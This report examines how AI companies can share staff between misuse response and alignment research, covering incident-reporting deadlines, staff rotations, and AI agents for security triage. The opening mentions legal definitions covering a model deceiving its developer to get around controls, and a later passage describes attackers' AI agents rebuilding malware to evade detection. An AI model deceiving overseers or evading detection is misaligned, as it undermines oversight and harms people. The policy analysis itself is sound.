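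A company gets no extra time under either set of deadlines if it doesn't yet know whether a user or the model caused the harm. In California, whether it has to report at all can depend on the cause. The law's definition includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To apply that second part, lawyers need someone who can judge whether the model was being deceptive. The EU code asks companies to report the model's inputs and outputs, as far as they know them. Threat investigators are best placed to explain a user's requests, and alignment researchers are best placed to explain an unexpected response.

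The dates from July show how tight the timing is. It is debatable whether either rule covers an attack by a model under test. If the EU's five-day limit had applied from July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, the first report would have been due on July 25. OpenAI published its full explanation on August 26, 37 days after making the link. Anthropic took 38 days from finding its three incidents to publishing the account that included alignment problems. A first report can be incomplete, so nobody would have had to finish the research in five days, but both groups would have been needed to decide what the company could safely say.

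OpenAI has also set itself shorter deadlines. Under its voluntary system for reporting misalignment, any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, can take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead on the alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was doing this because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure. The system could make OpenAI more open, but it also regularly gives alignment staff urgent work unrelated to misuse.

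### What a barrier against misuse work leaves out

A rule that stops managers from lending alignment researchers to the misuse-response team would not have kept them out of the July investigations. The rule might not have applied, because the researchers were investigating misaligned models, which is part of their job. In the illustrative staffing model, ten researchers who spent five weeks on such an investigation and four weeks getting back into their projects would lose 90 person-weeks, or 4.3% of the year's research. That is half the loss from lending 15 researchers for an eight-week surge in misuse, and hiring more fraud investigators would save almost none of those 90 person-weeks.

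Letting managers borrow researchers for misalignment but not for misuse could also affect how people classify unclear cases. The head of an overloaded response team would have a reason to call a doubtful case misalignment, while a research manager who wants to protect a project would have a reason to call it misuse. Both may be sincere, since the evidence in the first few days can support either view. No public report describes such a dispute, but the two plans in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's change of diagnosis show how easily one could arise.

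The company would avoid this argument by limiting the total time researchers spend on incidents, whatever the cause. It would still need some alignment researchers at the start, with access to the security team's records. They could leave once it was clear that a person had directed the attack and the model had just followed instructions. If the model had acted on its own, the threat investigators could return to their other cases after tracing the damage, while a few researchers stayed to find out why.

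## How can staff move between the groups without research losing its people?

A company can lend researchers to a misuse-response team without depleting its research staff if it lends only a few at a time and sets their return dates in advance. Getting them back may be harder than lending them, because some people prefer the new work and the borrowing team may come to depend on them.

### What a company gains

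The most obvious benefit of moving staff between groups is extra help in an emergency. More than 3,300 employees of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supported the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service*, 2016). The CDC already had a corps of outbreak investigators, but the pandemic was far too big for them to handle alone.

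Researchers who help with misuse cases also learn how real attackers behave. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well users coordinated the parts of an attack mattered more than technical skill, which no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest. A researcher who had spent a month on such cases would be less likely to design a monitor that looks only for signs of technical skill.

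A chance to move can make a responder's job more attractive. In Container Solutions' *Jennifer Mace on How Google Does SRE*, Mace, an engineer, says Google has trained staff from its Atlanta data centres to become site reliability engineers. Another of her colleagues had a physics doctorate and worked as a business manager before retraining. An AI company could offer its investigators a similar route into research. Most would need training in machine learning, but they could start by making simulated attacks more realistic. The people research gains this way could make up for some of those it loses.

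### What it costs

A researcher on loan loses research time and needs more time to get back into the work afterward. The loan may also become permanent without anyone planning it. Someone who builds a classifier during a surge may be the only person who knows how to repair it, so the response team has a good reason to ask for another month. If the research manager has dropped the old project in the meantime, the researcher has less to return to.

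A loan agreement can reduce the risk that a borrowed researcher never returns to research by naming the person who will take over the classifier they work on and keeping their research project open. AI companies have not published figures on how often such loans become permanent.

### Do researchers do worse work outside their field?

Researchers' work generally has less influence when they move away from what they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, found this pattern in nearly every field after studying millions of scientific papers and patents. For papers, they measured the size of a move, or *pivot*, by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the same author cited before:

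*φ* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* is a list of how often the new paper cites each journal, and *b* is the same list for the author's earlier papers. The result is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the lists have no journals in common. For example, an author who used to cite journals X and Y equally and now cites Y and Z equally has a pivot of 0.5.

The main measure of a paper's impact was whether it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The larger the researcher's pivot, the less likely a paper was to reach the top 5%, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades. It affected researchers at every career stage, so inexperience doesn't explain it.

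The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to a surge, because it drew researchers from many fields into urgent work. Papers about COVID-19 were cited a lot, but those by authors who had moved far from their earlier work did worse than those by authors who had stayed closer to it. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty among researchers who had to change direction after journals retracted work they had relied on. This makes it less likely that the pattern exists only because struggling researchers choose to move.

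An anonymous reviewer of the working paper praised the data in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that some of the penalty might have other explanations, such as rewards that take time to arrive, and questioned measuring pivots by journal rather than by field.

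An AI company can't use the study to estimate how much research it would lose by lending someone for eight weeks. The study measures the impact of work in the new area, but the main loss from lending a researcher is the work left undone in the old one. It also doesn't measure how long researchers take to resume their old work. Citations are a poor way to judge emergency work, since a classifier that stops an attack next week is useful even if nobody cites it.

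The results are more relevant to the choice of task. For an interpretability researcher, building a probe for the response team is a small pivot, while tracing the owners of a fake think tank is a very large one. If the penalty applies to work inside companies, lending the researcher to build the probe would produce more for the same amount of lost research. The study also gives a reason to be cautious about permanent transfers, because good alignment researchers may not do equally good research on misuse.

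### Google's six-month rotation

Google has a programme called Mission Control that lets product developers work as site reliability engineers for six months. It is meant to increase the number of engineers who understand how to run a large and reliable service, according to *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2016). Any developer can take part with their manager's permission, Mace said, so the team that would lose the developer can refuse.

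Paul Newson had been a software engineer at Google and was helping outside programmers use its products when he began a rotation on the team responsible for Google Compute Engine, which rents out computing power. About two months in, he said in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *Site Reliability Engineering with Paul Newson* that he did not yet understand the team's process for responding to incidents. He hoped to train that quarter and go on call the next.

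He had still been useful. When Google was about to open a new data-centre region to customers, he collected advice from experienced colleagues and turned it into a plan that the engineers on call carried out. But an eight-week surge that began on the day he arrived would have ended before he could take a shift. This is only one person's experience, and Google had no reason to hurry. An alignment researcher working on a familiar kind of classifier could start much sooner.

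At the end of the six months, developers can return to their old team or transfer to reliability engineering, and about half transfer. That helps Google's reliability group, which had roughly 2,000 engineers in 2016 and found it hard to hire more, but losing people at that rate would be a serious problem for an alignment team. If four of a company's 40 alignment researchers took part each year, the rotation would use 5% of the group's research time. If half of them stayed with the response team, the group would lose ten people in five years unless it replaced them.

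Google's figure may be a poor guide to what alignment researchers would do. People who volunteer for Mission Control are often curious about the job, and many find they can still spend most of their time writing code. An alignment researcher who cares mainly about future systems may be more eager to return. A company could also make returning the default, require anyone who wants to stay to apply for a vacancy, and give the research team money to hire a replacement.

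Mace said developers who do go back can design new products with reliability in mind from the start. But neither Mace nor Newson gave figures on whether those products failed less often, so there is better evidence that the programme attracts people to reliability work than that it improves product development.

### What people bring back

Better evidence about returning staff comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research. The NSF borrows academics from universities, usually for one or two years, to run its reviews of grant proposals. Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, in *Learning by Seconding*, studied what happened to these academics' university colleagues after the academics returned.

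The researchers compared the colleagues with similar scientists in similar departments that had no returning academic. They focused on 431 scientists who had received no NSF money in the previous five years. They estimate that colleagues of a returning academic raised about $138,000 more from the NSF over the next five years than they otherwise would have. Most of the increase came in the second and third years. In interviews, academics described helping colleagues choose promising topics, present their ideas and follow the application process.

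The effect was larger when the returning academic had worked in the department longer. This suggests that an established researcher may be better than a new hire at bringing back knowledge from a response team, because colleagues already know whom to ask. Much of the benefit is therefore lost if the researcher never returns.

Grant money is an imperfect measure of the benefit to research, because knowing how a funder makes decisions can help win grants without improving the research. Kolympiris and colleagues also did not measure how much research the borrowed academics gave up, and they could trace only 37 departments with a returning academic. The results show that people can pass on what they learn during a loan, but not that the knowledge is worth the lost research time.

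In the five years before they left, the academics who went to the NSF published an average of about 9 articles, compared with 23 for their colleagues. Before that, they had published slightly more than their colleagues. Perhaps people volunteer when their research has slowed or their interests are changing. If so, an AI company would lose less research by asking for volunteers between projects than by taking whoever has the most suitable skills.

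### Recruiting people for emergencies

The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service recruits doctors, scientists, nurses and veterinarians for a two-year fellowship that includes emergency work, rather than borrowing established researchers. It chooses about 80 people a year from more than 500 applicants.

New officers take a course of about four weeks, according to *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (So, Winquist and colleagues, 2022). They then work at the CDC or a health department, where they learn mostly on the job under experienced supervisors. When a state or country formally asks for help with an outbreak, the CDC sends some of them to investigate.

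Between 2005 and 2014, 698 officers took part in 807 of these investigations. They made 1,522 trips, a little over two each, and did other public health work in between. A company that hires spare responders has to decide what they should do in quiet weeks. The CDC gives its officers a useful job that they can leave for a while.

Each investigation begins with a form that sets out the problem, the people involved and the objectives, and ends with a written report. An AI company could use a similar form whenever it lends a researcher. The form would take a few minutes to fill in and would record who asked for help and what the researcher was supposed to do.

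About half of the investigations led to at least one publication. The median time from the start of an investigation to a full scientific paper was 828 days, although shorter reports in the CDC's own bulletin took about 196 days. If an AI company waited for full papers, its alignment researchers would learn about attacks long after attackers had changed their methods.

More than 85% of recent graduates went straight into public health work. In a sample of leadership posts at the CDC and health departments, So and colleagues found that 185 of the 353 people who had held them were former officers. These figures are good evidence that emergency work can be part of a successful career, but weaker evidence that the fellowship made people into leaders, because a programme that accepts about one applicant in six probably chooses many who would have done well anyway.

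Even with this corps, a big emergency draws in other staff. By November 2015, about 2,000 CDC staff and officers had gone into the field to help with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa and the United States. A company with a dedicated corps therefore still needs to decide which other employees would join a very large response and when they would return to their usual work.

### Five arrangements compared

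AI companies have not published comparisons of ways to share staff. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above and on what developers have tried.

| Arrangement | Research time protected | Response speed | Knowledge shared | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cross-trained reserve | Most of it | Help within days | Some, through the members of the reserve | An executive above both groups |
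| Fixed-term rotation | Less, but the loss is predictable | Slow if people start during a surge | A lot, if they return | Managers who extend a stay, or staff who choose not to return |
| Permanent team between the groups | Most for other researchers, less for the team | Immediate | A lot within the team | The team's manager |
| Reserved staff and compute | Most, if leaders keep the promise | No extra help | Little | The chief executive or whoever sets budgets |
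| Shared case records without shared staff | Nearly all | No extra staff | Facts and examples, but less practical skill | Staff responsible for privacy or investigations |

Because a small reserve is so easy to call on, managers can come to treat every busy month as a surge, and the five people in the reserve gradually become part-time responders. The company could prevent this by agreeing on a maximum length for each loan and a trigger for calling on the reserve, such as a certain number of urgent cases that have waited more than a week.

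Separate reporting lines would make it easier for the research manager to object. Google's reliability engineers have their own directors and vice presidents, and Mace thought they would lose their leverage if they reported to executives whose main aim was to launch new features.

The reserve's other weakness is training, because people forget skills they don't use. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* recommends that developers keep doing a small part of the incident work on their services, even after reliability engineers take over most of it. It suggests giving one developer a permanent place on the on-call rota. Having five reserve researchers each spend two weeks a year with the response team would take only about 0.5% of a 40-person research group's time, not counting the time they need to get back into their research.

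A rotation is most likely to fail because people don't come back to research. Managers may also send whoever they can most easily spare, which protects research but means that the response team gets less help and research colleagues have less to learn from the people who return. Rotations are a slow way to find extra staff, because newcomers may still be in training when a surge begins. They work better for developing careers and spreading knowledge, and people who have completed one could later join the reserve.

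Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team is the clearest example of a permanent team between the groups. Such a team can turn into a second response team if urgent requests take up all its time. Other alignment researchers may also stop paying attention to misuse because they assume the team is handling it. Both risks depend partly on where the team's members work. Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles* describes putting a new reliability engineer in a product team, in an operations team or in a role advising several teams, and recommends choosing partly by the problems expected in the next 12 months. An AI company could do the same and move the team closer to research once its worst safeguard problems are over.

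Reserving staff and compute can protect research, but only if leaders provide what they promised. OpenAI pledged computing power to its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered it. The arrangement can also isolate researchers so much that they hear nothing about real attacks. It is still a useful addition to the other arrangements, because researchers who stay on a project can do little without compute for experiments.

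Shared records take the least time from research, but they can fail without anyone noticing. Researchers may not read them, or investigators may remove too much detail for them to be useful. Written records also leave out a lot of practical knowledge, such as which warning signs an experienced investigator ignores. Unlike a case file, the academics who returned from the NSF could answer their colleagues' questions.

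For a company with a few dozen alignment researchers, a small reserve with shared records seems the best starting point. The reserve gives some help during a surge, and the records let everyone else learn from cases without leaving their projects. If classifiers need constant attention, a permanent team would make more sense than calling up the same reserve every month.

### Can AI agents replace borrowed staff?

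AI agents can already do some of the work that a response team might want extra people for. Evidence from 2026 more strongly supports using them to sort routine alerts than to complete difficult investigations.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents on 1,247 security alerts from a recording of a four-day attack on a company network. Of these, 225 came from the attack and the rest from harmless activity. An agent started with one alert, searched the network's records for more evidence, and either closed the alert or sent it to a human analyst.

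Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

The researchers then divided the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, and a third looks for flaws in the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it. The fourth makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. It needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to a person, because people may never look at a closed alert again.

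This design missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, or about seven, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Roughly a dozen of the alerts it sent were harmless. At these error rates, if only ten of 10,000 alerts were real attacks, analysts would get nearly all ten along with about 120 false alarms, which would still save them a great deal of work.

However, the test was easier than it looks. All but five of the attack alerts came from two detection rules about web-server errors, which produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Sending every alert from those two rules to an analyst would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the four agents. The agents weren't given this information, so their improvement over the other designs is real, but the test can't show how well they would handle a wider range of attacks.

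The alerts also came from computer networks rather than from people's conversations with a model, where an investigator often has to judge what someone intends.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test based on the daily work of threat analysts, found that language models could substantially reduce analysts' workload. The models still had trouble picking out the important reports without passing on too many, and identifying the techniques an attacker had used. One company nevertheless uses an agent from the project in its daily threat-intelligence work, and people can check the agent's output.

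Anthropic plans to have an automated investigation system by January 2027. At first, the system will look only for possible cyberattacks, and only on some of the company's products. If it works, it will therefore help with hacking cases before it helps with propaganda or fraud.

Attackers are automating their work too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, probably Russian spies, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt it if so. In another case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A response team may need its own agents to keep up.

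Working out who is behind an attack may also get harder. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a government or another well-funded group was responsible. Anthropic no longer considers this reliable, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. Attribution is therefore likely to keep needing people.

If agents took over 40% of the work in the illustrative surge, the 20 responders could almost handle the rest. But agents would probably take the easiest cases first, and the response team would need machine-learning experts to build the system and find out why it wrongly closed a case. Automation therefore seems likely to reduce the overall need for borrowed staff more than the need for alignment researchers. A company should wait until its agents have handled a real surge before it disbands its reserve.

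### What can outsiders check?

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, with some deadlines that outsiders can check. The company also archives old goals and says it will try not to make goals less ambitious just because it has failed to meet them.

The public version leaves out some details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Employees are therefore better placed than outsiders to notice if the company quietly neglects a goal, though they may not be free to say so.

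In May 2026 Anthropic decided not to set a new goal on how long it keeps data, because it already had a major project on the subject and thought other internal pressure would be enough. It might have retired its alignment goal in October for similar reasons, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it did or whether it lost interest.

Anthropic also didn't specify in the goals it listed in May how many staff or how much compute alignment research should get. A company could meet every deadline on such a list while its long-term research shrank, so it would be useful to add a measure of resources.

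Compute may be easier to measure than researchers' attention, because a company's systems already record which jobs use its processors, but the result still depends on what the company counts as safety. Suppose alignment experiments and monitoring each use 5% of a company's compute. If monitoring doubles, the company can report that safety's share has risen from 10% to 15%, even though research has gained nothing. The company should report long-term research separately.

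The company would also need to publish both the amount of compute alignment researchers get and their share of the total, since a rapidly growing company can give them more every year while their share falls. It should report how much they used as well as how much it set aside, because if half the alignment team is on loan to the response team, the team's allocation may look generous while much of it goes unused. Even good compute figures would miss research that needs few experiments, so the company would still have to count the weeks researchers spend on other work.

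Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree that their management bodies will oversee the resources of the people responsible for managing serious risks. These resources, which include staff, money, information and compute, must be appropriate to the risks.

The code does not set a minimum number of staff or reserve any for long-term research. The risks it covers include both misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control, so a company that moved ten alignment researchers to misuse response could argue that its effort on serious risks had not changed. A regulator would learn more by asking whether work on loss of control still had enough staff and compute after the move.
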